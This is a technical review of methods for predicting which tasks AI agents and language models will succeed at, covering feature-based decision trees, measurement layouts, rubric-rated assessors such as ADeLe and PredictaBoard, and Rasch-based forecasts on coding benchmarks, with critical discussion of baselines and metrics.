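Squared error needs no such conversion, so it is the fairer measure. Replacing the overall average with the agent's own lowers squared error by 7.2 points, and adding all the features lowers it by another 2.8, so most of the improvement comes from knowing which agent is attempting the task. The 2.8 points are still useful. By the variance formula for the Brier score, they equal the gain from splitting an agent's tasks into two equal groups whose success rates differ by about 33 percentage points.

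The conclusion about the three relevant features also weakens a little. Burnell and colleagues say that these capture most of what can be predicted from all the features. Measured by error rates, the three features deliver 94% of the full tree's gain over the agent's average, but measured by squared error they deliver 79%. (Formal tests of whether a few features are enough come later.)

### Could the tree have recognised the tasks?

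Burnell and colleagues do not say whether their 75/25 split kept all the results for a task together. If they split individual results at random, the training data included about 50 other agents' results on the same task for each hidden result. Size and distance vary almost continuously, so a particular combination could identify a single task. The tree could then predict that this task is hard without learning anything about size or distance that would help with a new one.

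Even hiding whole tasks might not prevent this entirely. The competition used three variations of each task, so a hidden task could have two near-copies in the training data.

The correlations give a rough check of how much this matters. If they were calculated over single passes and failures, as the label "passed trial" suggests, a straight-line model of the three relevant features would explain about 7% of the variance in outcomes and lower the squared error by about 1.7 points. The three-feature tree lowered it by 2.2 points. Most of the tree's gain could therefore come from simple effects that are the same for every agent, rather than from recognising tasks. But those effects were measured on the same 99 tasks, and they would probably be somewhat weaker on new ones.

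A random split would also have allowed a stronger baseline, a forecast based on how other agents did on the same task. The table includes no such forecast, although an average of about 50 results per task would be fairly precise. *Learning Embeddings for Sequential Tasks Using Population of Agents* (2023) later included one, IgnoreAgent, which predicts success if a randomly chosen agent would complete the task more than half the time. Ge and colleagues, also in later work, hide single results and compare their model with one that, like the Rasch model, uses only fitted abilities and difficulties. If the tree could not beat a baseline of this kind, the hand-coded features would be unnecessary for predicting missing results.

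If no task appeared in both the training and test sets, no such baseline was available, and the 16% improvement is evidence that task features help predict performance on new tasks of the same simple kind. Readers can't tell from the published comparison which of these two questions it answers.

### The guidelines

Burnell and colleagues offer their analysis as an example of a ten-step procedure that others can apply to existing benchmarks:

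1. Choose a benchmark that records results for single tasks.
2. Find features that someone can extract or annotate for each task.
3. Decide from theory which features should affect success and which should not.
4. Check how the features relate to the results.
5. Pick a few features, preferably ones that don't overlap much, and draw the grids.
6. Train predictive models on all the features and on subsets, and compare them with averages.
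7. Use the grids and models to assess each agent across the range of each feature.
8. Identify the conditions in which an agent is reliable, and test more advanced skills only there.
9. Use the weak areas to improve the benchmark or the agent.
10. Repeat with better features or more tests.

The eighth step prevents a common misreading of test results. If an agent can't reach a distant reward in an open arena, we can't tell from its failure to find a hidden one at the same distance whether it understands that hidden objects still exist.

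For the sixth step, someone who wants to predict results on new tasks should hide whole tasks, along with any variations of them, and score every forecast by the same rule. The ninth and tenth steps also need some caution, because a confident forecast for an empty cell of the grid may be an extrapolation from easier tasks. Burnell and colleagues suggest that testing is less necessary in empty cells where the tree predicts almost certain success, but the tree gives an empty region the success rate of whichever past cases its questions group with that region.

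### Measurement layouts

A decision tree can predict an agent's results without estimating what the agent can do. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) extend this objection to simpler feature models such as logistic regression, whose weights depend on which tasks were in the test. They also point out that a flexible model may learn that an agent succeeds at low and high levels of a demand but fails in between, which is rarely how abilities work.

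Measurement layouts are meant to avoid both problems. A layout is a set of equations that a domain expert writes in advance to link an agent's unknown abilities to the measured demands of a task. Like the Rasch model, it compares ability with difficulty, but it allows several abilities. It also takes difficulty from the task's features instead of fitting it to the results, so researchers can fit a layout to a single agent without results from any others.

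The method's developers built a layout in 2023 for the 69 simple Animal-AI tasks. It gives each agent a navigation ability N, a visual ability V, a left-right bias R and a noise level e. For a task with reward distance D and size demand S (higher for smaller rewards), the equations are

navigation = σ(N − D(1 + B/2) + R·X)

vision = σ(V − S)

P(success) = (1 − e) × navigation × vision + e × k.

B is 0 if the reward is in front of the agent, 0.5 if it is to the side and 1 if it is behind, so a reward behind the agent counts as 50% further away. X is −1 if the reward is on the left, 0 if it is in the centre and 1 if it is on the right. The constant k depends on the agent's average success rate. Because the equations multiply navigation by vision, good vision can't make up for an inability to reach the reward.

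Fitting starts with a wide range of possible values for each unknown. Bayes' rule then gives more weight to the values that make the agent's observed successes and failures more likely. The result is a range of plausible abilities, which the same equations turn into forecasts for new tasks. Juohmaru, for example, has an estimated N of 2.50 and V of 0.92. If we ignore its bias and noise, its chance of reaching a reward straight ahead with D = 1 and S = 0.5 is σ(1.5) × σ(0.42) = 0.82 × 0.60 = 0.49. If the same reward is behind it at D = 3, the chance is σ(−2) × 0.60 = 0.07.

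The estimates are reported with their uncertainty, which can keep readers from drawing overconfident conclusions from a grid. For instance, Sparklemotion's left-right bias is 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.81, so the results do not establish that it favours either side.

To test the forecasts, the developers hid 20% of the tasks, fitted a separate layout to each agent's remaining results, and repeated this 15 times. This avoids one weakness of the earlier comparison, because no layout was fitted to other agents' results on the hidden tasks. The layouts had lower Brier scores than the agents' own averages for about half of the 68 agents, those with success rates between 20% and 70%.

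The forecasts for very strong agents are poor partly because of the equations. V cannot exceed 1.9, the top of the scale for size, so the vision term cannot exceed σ(1.9) = 0.87 even for the largest reward. The agent Ironbar completed 99% of the tasks, but the layout, using its estimated abilities, never predicts more than about an 86% chance of success, so its plain average is a much better forecast. A steeper curve would allow more confident predictions, but researchers still often choose the slope by convention. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), which applies layouts to office work, also fixes the slope at 1 and leaves estimating it to future research.

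The developers ran a second test in which they knew the right answer, because one team had invented 30 artificial agents and written rules for when each would succeed. The agents' tasks tested object permanence, the understanding that hidden objects continue to exist. Another team designed the layout without seeing the rules. On hidden tasks, the layout had a better (lower) Brier score than the agent's average for 21 agents, tied for 4 and did worse for 5. The mean Brier score across all 30 agents was 0.127 for the layout and 0.178 for the average.

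How much predictions from the arena's layout improved on the average depended on why the agents failed. One agent succeeded 95% of the time without lava in the arena and 10% of the time with it. For that agent, predictions from the layout scored 0.067 and the average scored 0.250 (lower is better). Another agent succeeded on 90% of tasks whatever their features, and the average did slightly better, scoring 0.089 against 0.099. Two agents had no object permanence but always went to where they had last seen the reward. The layout-based analysis wrongly indicated that they had object permanence, and it also predicted their results less well than the average did. Since the first team built most of the agents around measurable features, the test shows that layouts can recover such patterns, but not how common the patterns are in real agents.

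Results from real agents in more complicated settings are less favourable. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) covers a contest in which agents built on language models had to handle social situations that mix cooperation and competition. Layouts predicted scores about as well as linear regression and less well than XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. For some agents, all of these models did worse than the baseline.

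A layout may be worth fitting because it describes an agent's strengths, even when another model predicts better. Tešić and colleagues applied layouts to the Melting Pot contest, in which groups of agents face situations that often reward cooperation. The top-scoring entries tended to do well in scenarios that required no cooperative ability, and some lower-scoring ones appeared to be better cooperators. This fits the contest organisers' report that the winner used hard-coded rules for particular environments. However, an agent's ability profile is only as trustworthy as the layout's equations, and the Concordia analysis shows profiles only for agents whose layouts explained at least 35% of the variance in held-out scores.

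## Do features predict which questions a language model will answer correctly?

Every task for the simulated animals placed a reward of some size at some distance, so size and distance were obvious features. Questions for language models share no such measurements. A chemistry problem and a legal case have little in common except that both are text, so researchers first have to turn the text into features.

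### Training an assessor

To build an assessor for one language model, researchers

1. run the model on several thousand questions with known answers and record a 1 or a 0 for each;
2. turn the text of each question into a list of numbers;
3. fit a classifier that takes these numbers and outputs a probability of success;
4. compare its forecasts with the model's results on questions kept out of the fitting.

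Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, write the third step as choosing the parameters φ that minimise

Σᵢ ℓ(h_φ(f(qᵢ)), zᵢ),

where qᵢ is the text of a question, f(qᵢ) its features, zᵢ the recorded result and h_φ the classifier. The loss ℓ is larger the further a forecast is from the result (the logarithmic score is a common choice). Researchers often fit several classifiers and keep the one that does best on a separate validation set. The finished assessor needs only the text of a new question. It uses neither the correct answer nor the model's response, so one can consult it before running the model.

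The second step allows the most choice. One option is an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Older methods such as GloVe and Word2Vec give each word a list, which researchers average across the words in the question. Newer methods process the whole text at once, and OpenAI's produces 3,072 numbers per question. With embeddings, a classifier can learn that a model tends to fail on questions similar to those it failed before, but the individual numbers have no meaning that a person could check.

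Another option is to fine-tune a small language model to make the forecast. Researchers replace its last layer with one that outputs a probability of success, then train the small model on questions paired with the other model's results. This merges the second and third steps, because the small model learns its own features from the text.

The third option is to rate each question's demands, such as how much logical reasoning it requires, on scales with written rubrics. People can do this, but a language model can do it for thousands of questions.

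### One assessor for many models

All of this has to be repeated for each new language model, starting with several thousand graded answers. Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo looked for a method that needs fewer graded answers from each new model. They trained a single assessor on the results of older models. Its inputs were the features of the question and a list of which of about 100 fixed reference questions the model had answered correctly. To get forecasts for a new model, one only has to run it on the reference questions.

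They tested this on two collections of questions. HELM-Lite provided 4,285 questions and 30 models, and they kept the models from Anthropic and Meta for testing. They assembled the second collection, 37,529 reasoning questions, from 22 existing datasets and ran 14 OpenAI models on it, training on older models and testing on four versions of GPT-4.

When the test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions, the shared assessor did only slightly worse than assessors trained on each new model's full results. It usually did at least as well as two simpler methods, one that used only the 100 results and one that treated all the older models as a single model. Choosing the reference questions at random worked about as well as choosing them by clustering or factor analysis.

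The researchers then left whole kinds of questions, such as arithmetic or causal reasoning, out of the training data. Accuracy fell for every method, and for some kinds even the assessors trained on the new model's full results did poorly. On several of these tests, the simpler methods beat the shared assessor. OpenAI's embeddings, the best features on familiar datasets, were often worse than Word2Vec on unfamiliar ones. The assessors may have learned which topics in the training data were hard, which didn't help them predict performance on new topics.

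### PredictaBoard

In PredictaBoard, Pacchiardi and colleagues tested assessors on a larger set of 41 language models, including three versions of GPT-4o. They trained the assessors on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 11,383 multiple-choice questions in 14 subject areas. Combining four kinds of text features with three classifiers (two forms of logistic regression, and XGBoost) gave 12 assessors for each model and 492 model-assessor pairs in all.

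On held-out MMLU-Pro questions, most pairs did about as well as forecasting the model's average for every question. Only a few did clearly better, with an AUC near 0.7 or a Winkler score near 0.15, where a Winkler score of 0 is no better than the average. No kind of text feature was consistently best. XGBoost had lower Winkler scores than logistic regression, which the researchers attribute to XGBoost's poor calibration. Small language models fine-tuned as assessors were not competitive.

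If a model is much better at psychology than at law, for example, even an AUC of 0.7 may come partly from recognizing a question's subject. The model's average score in each subject would be a harder baseline to beat.

The researchers then applied the same assessors to 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks that earlier language models found difficult. They measured the share of questions one could give to the model while keeping its error rate below a set limit. That share was lower than on MMLU-Pro, and different pairs of model and assessor had the highest shares. Because the share depends on the model's accuracy as well as on the assessor, it does not show how much worse the forecasts became.

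### Rating questions with rubrics

Results published a month later look much better. Lexin Zhou and colleagues introduced ADeLe (short for annotated demand levels) in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. ADeLe is a set of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, each rated for what it demands. *Nature* published the study in 2026, according to the AlphaGalileo press release *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*. The March 2025 preprint reports tests on 15 language models, from Babbage-002, which answered 10% of the questions correctly, to OpenAI's o1, which answered 84%.

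Of the 18 rating scales, eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning or understanding other people's beliefs, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two are atypicality, which is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books or online, and volume, which reflects how long a competent person would need. A separate measure, unguessability, is the chance of getting the question wrong by guessing, so it is 75% for a question with four options.

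On the scale for knowledge of the natural sciences, for example, level 0 means that the question requires no such knowledge, and levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. The rubric describes each level and gives three example questions per level. GPT-4o receives the rubric and a question, reasons step by step and then rates the question with a whole number from 0 to 5. It rates each question separately on every scale, for a total of 289,944 ratings.

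To make levels comparable across scales, Zhou and colleagues used the rule of thumb that about one person in 10^(L−1) can answer a question at level L. Everyone should manage level 1, and one person in 10,000 should manage level 5. One of their own examples, the Sally-Anne test, fits this rule badly. In the test, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. They suggest rating it level 4 for understanding other minds, which implies that one person in a thousand gets it right, but most children pass by about the age of five. This may not matter much for prediction, because a decision tree uses only the order of the levels, not the distances between them.

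Five of the researchers checked GPT-4o's ratings on 50 questions per scale, with three of them rating each question. After they discussed their larger disagreements, the index of agreement between their ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86, where 0.7 usually counts as good.

### Ability profiles

Researchers can also use the ratings to estimate a model's abilities. For natural science, Zhou and colleagues keep only the questions on which no other demand is rated higher than natural science. They calculate the model's success rate at each level and fit a falling S-shaped curve to these rates. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. For Llama-3.1-405B, Meta's largest model in the study, 3,785 questions met the condition and the estimated ability was 4.3. Repeating this for every scale gives 18 numbers, which form the model's ability profile.

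Like the capability score for the Animal-AI agents, the profile depends little on the mix of easy and hard questions. Adding hundreds of copies of each level 5 question would lower Llama-3.1-405B's average on this set from 62% to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3.

In the profiles, knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Models trained to reason at length before answering, such as o1, were stronger in logic and mathematics. They were also better at picking out relevant information and at understanding other minds, though only about 300 questions tested understanding of other minds.

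One can forecast from a profile without training a classifier. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) and a question with demands (0, 4, 1, 0). They expect failure, because the second ability falls short of the demand. They also tested a formula that turns each difference between ability and demand into a probability and then combines the probabilities:

forecast = (mean of σ(ability − demand)^r)^(1/r).

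Setting r = 1 gives the ordinary mean, and smaller values give more weight to the lowest probability. Of the three settings tested, r = 0.25 worked best. In the example, the four probabilities are 0.73, 0.12, 0.95 and 0.88, and the forecast (leaving out unguessability) is 0.57. This is slightly above even odds because the three high probabilities offset the low one. Multiplying the probabilities, as the measurement layouts for Animal-AI do, would give 0.07.

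On average across the 15 models, the formula reached an AUC of 0.76, but its forecasts were off by about 11 percentage points. Profiles help explain results, but a trained classifier makes better forecasts.

### How the three kinds of assessor compare

Zhou and colleagues trained three assessors for each language model. Two were random forests, which average the forecasts of many decision trees. One used the 18 ratings and unguessability, and the other used averaged GloVe embeddings. The third was a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives each assessor's AUC, with its calibration error in brackets. Both figures are averages across the language models, with more weight given to the more accurate ones. To calculate calibration error, the researchers sort the forecasts into ten ranges (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) and average the gaps between the mean forecast and the success rate in each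 range. An error of 0.01 is one percentage point.

| Held-out questions | Rubric ratings | Embeddings | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.84 (0.04) |
| From unseen tasks | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.79 (0.08) |
| From unseen benchmarks | 0.75 (0.04) | 0.48 (0.11) | 0.69 (0.12) |

On familiar tasks, predictions from the ratings rank questions no better than the fine-tuned model's, but they are better calibrated. Once the ratings exist, they also take little computation to use. Fitting the forest took 4 seconds per language model on an ordinary processor, while fine-tuning took 300 hours on a graphics processor.

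The ratings' advantage appears when the questions come from a new benchmark. This is probably because a level 4 in logical reasoning means something similar in any benchmark, whereas a model fine-tuned on question text can rely on wording typical of one benchmark. Logistic regression on the same ratings, a simpler classifier that adds up their effects, lost some of this advantage, with an AUC of 0.71 on unseen benchmarks.

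The results vary more across individual models. On unseen benchmarks, the AUC of the rating-based assessor fell only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o, but from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1. The falls for the other reasoning models were similarly large. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because the benchmarks cover only some combinations of demands and contain too few questions that strong models find hard. They expect broader and harder training questions to close the gap, but that is still a hypothesis. If they are right about the lack of hard questions, the same ratings would predict performance less well for models stronger than o1.

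The AUC of 0.48 for embeddings is worse than guessing, and for GPT-4o it was 0.40. The assessor may have learned patterns that reverse on new benchmarks, but the test itself can also produce such a score. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly on one benchmark and 30% on another of equal size, and an assessor learns only the average of its training data. When the easy benchmark is hidden, the assessor forecasts 0.3 for its questions, and when the hard one is hidden, it forecasts 0.9. Pooling these forecasts gives an AUC of 0.19. With 20 benchmarks the training averages would differ much less, but AUC depends only on how the forecasts are ranked, and easier benchmarks would still get lower forecasts. If the researchers pooled forecasts in this way, an assessor that learned only the average would score below 0.5, so the 0.75 for the ratings would be better than a comparison with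 0.5 suggests.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The best assessors in PredictaBoard had an AUC near 0.7, while those trained on ADeLe's ratings averaged 0.84 on familiar tasks. Most of this difference must come from something other than ADeLe's rubrics, because ADeLe's assessors trained on embeddings instead of ratings averaged 0.81, and similar embeddings did far worse in PredictaBoard.

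The most likely cause is the mix of questions. Zhou and colleagues calculated AUC separately for each language model, so differences between strong and weak models can't raise the score. But they pooled questions from 20 benchmarks, which range from simple date arithmetic to olympiad mathematics. If a model correctly answers 90% of the questions in half of the benchmarks and 50% in the other half, forecasting the benchmark's average for each question gives an AUC of 0.74, without identifying which questions within a benchmark are harder. PredictaBoard's main test used one benchmark, so differences between benchmarks couldn't raise its score.

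The baseline that Zhou and colleagues discuss is the model's average over all questions, which has an AUC of 0.5. The model's average on each benchmark would be a much stronger baseline for familiar tasks, and the rating-based assessor might beat it only slightly. Another of their results also suggests this. An assessor that used only atypicality, volume and unguessability, none of which measures a particular skill or area of knowledge, still had an AUC of 0.74. Unguessability depends largely on whether a question is multiple-choice, and questions in the same benchmark often share a format.

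Existing data could settle the comparison. About a third of ADeLe's questions come from MMLU-Pro, so one could calculate the rating-based assessor's AUC on those questions alone and compare it with PredictaBoard's results.

Differences in the data probably contribute too. Zhou and colleagues removed about a sixth of their original questions because GPT-4o had given them the lowest score for clarity, objectivity or the accuracy of the reference answer. They later removed another 12% because two language models did not clearly agree on whether GPT-4o had answered correctly. Removing these questions makes the remaining results less noisy and so easier to predict. The questions people ask in practice are not filtered this way.

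If GPT-4o's ratings partly reflect what is hard for GPT-4o itself, the effect is small. GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models, with an AUC of 0.88, but Llama-3.1-405B was close behind at 0.87.

The objection about benchmark averages is weaker for unseen benchmarks, because the forecaster has no average to use. Predicting from its questions that a new benchmark will be hard is useful, so the AUC of 0.75 on unseen benchmarks is better evidence for features than the 0.84 on familiar tasks. But it doesn't show how well features predict which questions within a new benchmark a model will answer correctly.

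### Asking the model itself

Instead of training an assessor, one could ask the language model whether it expects to succeed. Two studies from 2026 tested this.

*RPRA* (2026) tested whether models could predict the score that another language model would give their answers. Accuracy varied widely across datasets. Reasoning models were often more accurate, and smaller models typically did no better than guessing. Because accuracy depended so much on the dataset, the researchers then gave each model a "report card" with its most common score on each dataset. A model that copied the score from its card would predict the same score for every question in a dataset, much like a forecast based on the benchmark average.

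In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) tested 20 models, some as recent as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They analysed six benchmarks separately, so telling easy benchmarks from hard ones could not improve the results. Before each question, they asked the model whether it could answer, yes or no. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which ones were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes.

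Moran and Whiting compared models in pairs to test whether a model's confidence reflects its own particular strengths. If it does, then when model A predicts that it can answer a question and model B predicts that it can't, A should do better than B on that question. This happened slightly more often than chance, but the effect disappeared once they allowed for some models being better overall. A model's confidence predicted another model's success about as well as its own. When they removed the questions on which all the models agreed, confidence had almost no relation to success.

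Mathematics looked like an exception only in pairs of a reasoning model and an ordinary one. The reasoning models were solving the problem before reporting their confidence. Solving the problem first gives better forecasts, but it takes about as much compute as running the model on the task.

A model's yes-or-no prediction of whether it will answer correctly also leaves out information in the text it writes while judging its confidence. Moran and Whiting trained a simple classifier on surface features of that text. On three of the six benchmarks, the classifier predicted success better than the model's yes or no.

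These results concern what models report about themselves, so an assessor trained on a model's past results might still learn that model's particular weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues found little benefit from also training an assessor on other models' results. A single assessor trained on all 15 models, with the model's name as an extra feature, had an AUC of 0.84 on familiar tasks and 0.74 on unseen benchmarks, almost the same as 15 separate assessors. Other models' results add very little when a model already has thousands of graded answers, but they are more useful for a new model with only a hundred.

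## Do features predict which multi-step tasks an agent will complete?

An assessor for question answering can learn from thousands of graded answers by the same model. Results for agents are scarcer because each attempt can take many steps. Running one agent on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified costs about $350 to $500 on average. Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, has only 89 tasks. Researchers therefore usually pool the results of many agents. They can also draw features from more material, since a coding task comes with an issue (a written report of a bug), a repository, tests and often a reference solution.

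### From features to a predicted chance

Ge and colleagues build their forecasts in four steps:

1. Fit the Rasch model to the training results, which gives each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty β.
2. Turn each task into a list of numbers, f.
3. Find the weights w and the constant b that best predict the fitted difficulties from those numbers.
4. Calculate a new task's difficulty from its own numbers, and put it into the Rasch formula with the agent's ability.

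The third step is a ridge regression, which minimises

Σⱼ (βⱼ − w·fⱼ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

over the training tasks. The last term is the penalty on large weights, and λ sets its size. A new task's predicted difficulty is β̂ = w·f + b, and the forecast is σ(θ − β̂). If one more point on a rubric adds 0.5 to β̂, for example, an agent that had an even chance now has a 38% chance.

Ge and colleagues tried two kinds of features, an embedding and a set of 15 rubric grades. To get the embedding, they give a language model with 32 billion parameters the issue, the reference solution and a request to rate the task's difficulty. They then take the numbers its last layer produces and ignore any rating it might write. For the rubric, Claude Opus 4.6 reads the issue, the tests and the solution and grades 12 features, such as how much logical reasoning the task needs and how hard it is to check a fix. GPT-5.4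 explores the repository with 8 to 15 commands and grades the other three, which are the size of the code base, how widely the likely fix is spread and how complex the programming languages are.

Ten of the 15 grades concern the issue, but Claude sees the solution while grading, so its grade for how hard the cause will be to find may depend on knowing the cause. The main results apply to a benchmark designer who already has a solution. When Claude saw only the issue, the AUC on SWE-bench Verified was 0.786, compared with about 0.84 when it also saw the solution.

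Pooling agents in this way assumes that they mostly find the same tasks hard. *DARE* (Lee, Jung and Nam, 2026) tested this on 125 agents that had each attempted all of SWE-bench Verified. It divided the agents into two groups in several ways and compared each task's failure rate between the groups. The rank correlation was 0.92 between older and newer agents, 0.89 between weaker and stronger ones, and 0.91 between agents that used one common scaffold and the rest. It was lowest, at 0.81, between agents built on OpenAI's models and agents built on Anthropic's, partly because those groups had only 12 and 9 members. A single difficulty per task is therefore a good approximation on this benchmark, though it leaves out difficulty specific to one company's models.

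### Results on new tasks

Ge and colleagues tested the method on four coding benchmarks, hiding a fifth of the tasks at a time. SWE-bench Pro resembles SWE-bench Verified but has harder tasks and more varied repositories. In GSO, the agent has to make a program run at least 95% as fast as an expert's optimised version. The AUCs in the table pool all agents, so the baseline is the row for the agent's own average, not 0.5.

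| Forecast from | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own average | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
| Ability and embedding | 0.824 | 0.752 | 0.756 | 0.767 |
| Ability and rubric grades | 0.840 | 0.743 | 0.778 | 0.794 |
| Ability and both | 0.841 | 0.763 | 0.787 | 0.792 |
| Ability and fitted difficulty (ceiling) | 0.945 | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.932 |
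| Share of the gap closed by using both | 54% | 41% | 35% | 30% |

The last row is the gain over the average divided by the largest gain possible with fitted difficulties. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, this is (0.841 − 0.718)/(0.945 − 0.718) = 0.123/0.227, or 54%.

The ceiling is too high on the benchmarks with few agents, because luck in the runs being forecast inflates it more when each task has few attempts. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), which collects agents' results, including those of Ge and colleagues, counts only 15 agents for GSO and 14 for SWE-bench Pro.

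Ge and colleagues' test on single hidden results is a more realistic yardstick because the Rasch model is fitted to other agents' results on the task but not to the result it predicts. Its AUC was 0.940 on SWE-bench Verified, 0.875 on SWE-bench Pro, 0.814 on GSO and 0.925 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Measured against these figures, the features close about 55%, 49%, 72% and 31% of the gap, respectively. The comparison is rough because the two tests withhold different data, but it suggests that task features were almost as informative as the results of a dozen other agents on GSO.

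Terminal-Bench 2.0 has many agents, so this correction hardly changes its low share. Its tasks vary widely, and the regression was trained on only about 71 of them in each round. The share was low even though the features had an advantage on this benchmark, because Claude saw the designers' difficulty label ("easy", "medium" or "hard") for each task.

These comparisons don't include the agent's average score on each repository as a baseline. SWE-bench Verified draws its tasks from 12 repositories, and Claude's instructions include the repository's name. If agents do better on some repositories than on others, part of the gain could come from recognising the repository, and this baseline would have shown how much.

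### Splitting ability into model and scaffold

The method so far needs an ability for each agent, and agents rarely recur from one benchmark's public rankings to another's. Their language models and scaffolds recur much more often. Ge and colleagues therefore replace the agent's ability with a sum:

P(success) = σ(θ_model + θ_scaffold − β).

In the fit to all four benchmarks, the language model Claude Opus 4.5 has an ability of 2.61, the scaffold Claude Code has an ability of −0.71, and the average GSO task has a difficulty of 2.91, so the predicted chance of success is σ(−1.01) = 0.27. With the scaffold ForgeCode, whose ability is 0.77, the same model's predicted chance is σ(0.47) = 0.62. The formula can make these predictions even if neither pairing has been tested on GSO.

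Ge and colleagues' predictions for new pairings had an AUC of 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.923 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, close to the ceilings of 0.949 and 0.935. Predicting from the task's average gave 0.852 and 0.839.

These forecasts use no task features, since they estimate each task's difficulty from other agents' results. They are evidence for splitting an agent's ability between its language model and its scaffold, but the baseline is easy to beat. It predicts that every new agent will succeed at a task's average rate, so it can't separate strong agents from weak ones. A harder baseline would combine the task's average with the language model's average in other scaffolds.

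The evidence that model and scaffold abilities add together is weaker than the high AUCs suggest. Ge and colleagues got an AUC of 0.939 on hidden results by summing the two abilities, 0.937 by taking the larger, and 0.933 by multiplying them. Because AUC barely differs between these formulas, it cannot establish that a scaffold helps every model equally, as the sum assumes. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the average model also appeared in only about three scaffolds, which leaves little data for detecting unusually good or bad pairings.

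The ranking of scaffolds needs even more caution, because 46 of the 72 appear only once. The fit can't separate the effect of such a scaffold from the effect of the model it was paired with, and scaffolds that appear once with a strong model tend to receive high abilities. However, Claude Code's low rank has direct support. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in several other scaffolds than in Claude Code on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the only benchmark where Claude Code appears.

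Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, compared models and scaffolds without fitting abilities. They studied 19 agents, built from 14 language models and 8 scaffolds, on SWE-bench Verified. Agents with the same model succeeded and failed on the same tasks far more often than agents with the same scaffold. For example, two agents used the SWE-agent scaffold on a bug that needed a one-line fix. The agent with Claude 4 Sonnet reproduced the bug, made one edit and succeeded. The agent with GPT-4 found the right file but made 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests.

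Ge and colleagues also found that the differences between scaffolds shrink as language models improve. The formula can account for some of this even though it simply adds the scaffold's ability to the model's, because an extra 1 in ability raises a 50% chance of success to 73%, but a 90% chance only to 96%. If the differences shrink by more than that, the formula will overstate how much a good scaffold helps a strong model. Ge and colleagues expect a further problem as companies increasingly train models together with their own scaffolds, because a scaffold's ability may then depend on which model is in it.

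### Results on an unseen benchmark

Ge and colleagues estimated abilities for models and scaffolds, which let them train on three benchmarks and predict results on the fourth. On SWE-bench Pro, predictions from the rubric grades had an AUC of 0.696, compared with 0.571 for predictions from the language model's average on the other benchmarks. On GSO, the AUCs were 0.743 and 0.637. The ceiling was about 0.91 on both. Adding the embedding to the grades lowered the AUC to 0.674 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.719 on GSO. Similarly, in the question-answering assessors, embeddings lost far more of their predictive value on new benchmarks than rubric ratings did.

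Much of the improvement over the average may be unrelated to task features. The baseline uses a model's raw success rate, which is higher if the model was tested on easier benchmarks or with better scaffolds. The Rasch model corrects for both, so it can rank the agents more accurately even if it treats all tasks as equally hard.

The tests on new tasks indicate how much a better ranking of agents raises the AUC. In those tests, predicting from each agent's own average on the same benchmark gave an AUC of 0.656 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.718 on GSO. These averages rank the agents nearly correctly but contain no information about individual tasks. The forecasts for unseen benchmarks have AUCs only 0.040 and 0.025 higher. The comparison is rough because the two tests use somewhat different sets of agents, but it suggests that up to two thirds of the gain on SWE-bench Pro and three quarters of the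 gain on GSO could come from ranking agents better. Reporting the AUC for fitted abilities with all task difficulties set equal would show how much of the gain does.

### Beyond coding

Krsteski and Meyer tested a wider range of work. Their 5,230 tasks include coding, web navigation, office work, cybersecurity and machine learning, and some mathematics and knowledge questions that an agent can answer with few actions. They score predicted difficulties by rank correlation within benchmarks.

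Their most distinctive feature is based on entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is. They compute it as follows:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads descriptions of the task, its environment and the available actions, and writes out its reasoning in up to 4,000 tokens. It takes no actions.
2. A much smaller language model, Qwen3-8B-Base, goes through this text and assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position.
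3. The researchers keep the 100 most likely tokens at each position, rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, and calculate the entropy H = −Σ p ln p.
4. They summarise the entropies over the whole text, for example by their mean, their spread, and whether they rise or fall.

The entropy H is 0.69 when two next tokens are equally likely, and 0.13 when one has a probability of 97% and the other 3%. The idea is that reasoning about a hard task contains more steps that a small model can't predict. Krsteski and Meyer found that how entropy varies over the text adds information beyond its mean, since one unexpected condition late in a task can make the task hard without raising the mean much.

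| Features | Rank correlation, new tasks | Rank correlation, unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the text | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Embedding of the reasoning | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| Entropy from one small model | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| All features, with entropy from five models | 0.399 | 0.225 |

Random numbers scored close to zero. The full set also includes the disagreement between the five small models, information about the benchmark and simple properties of the text's structure.

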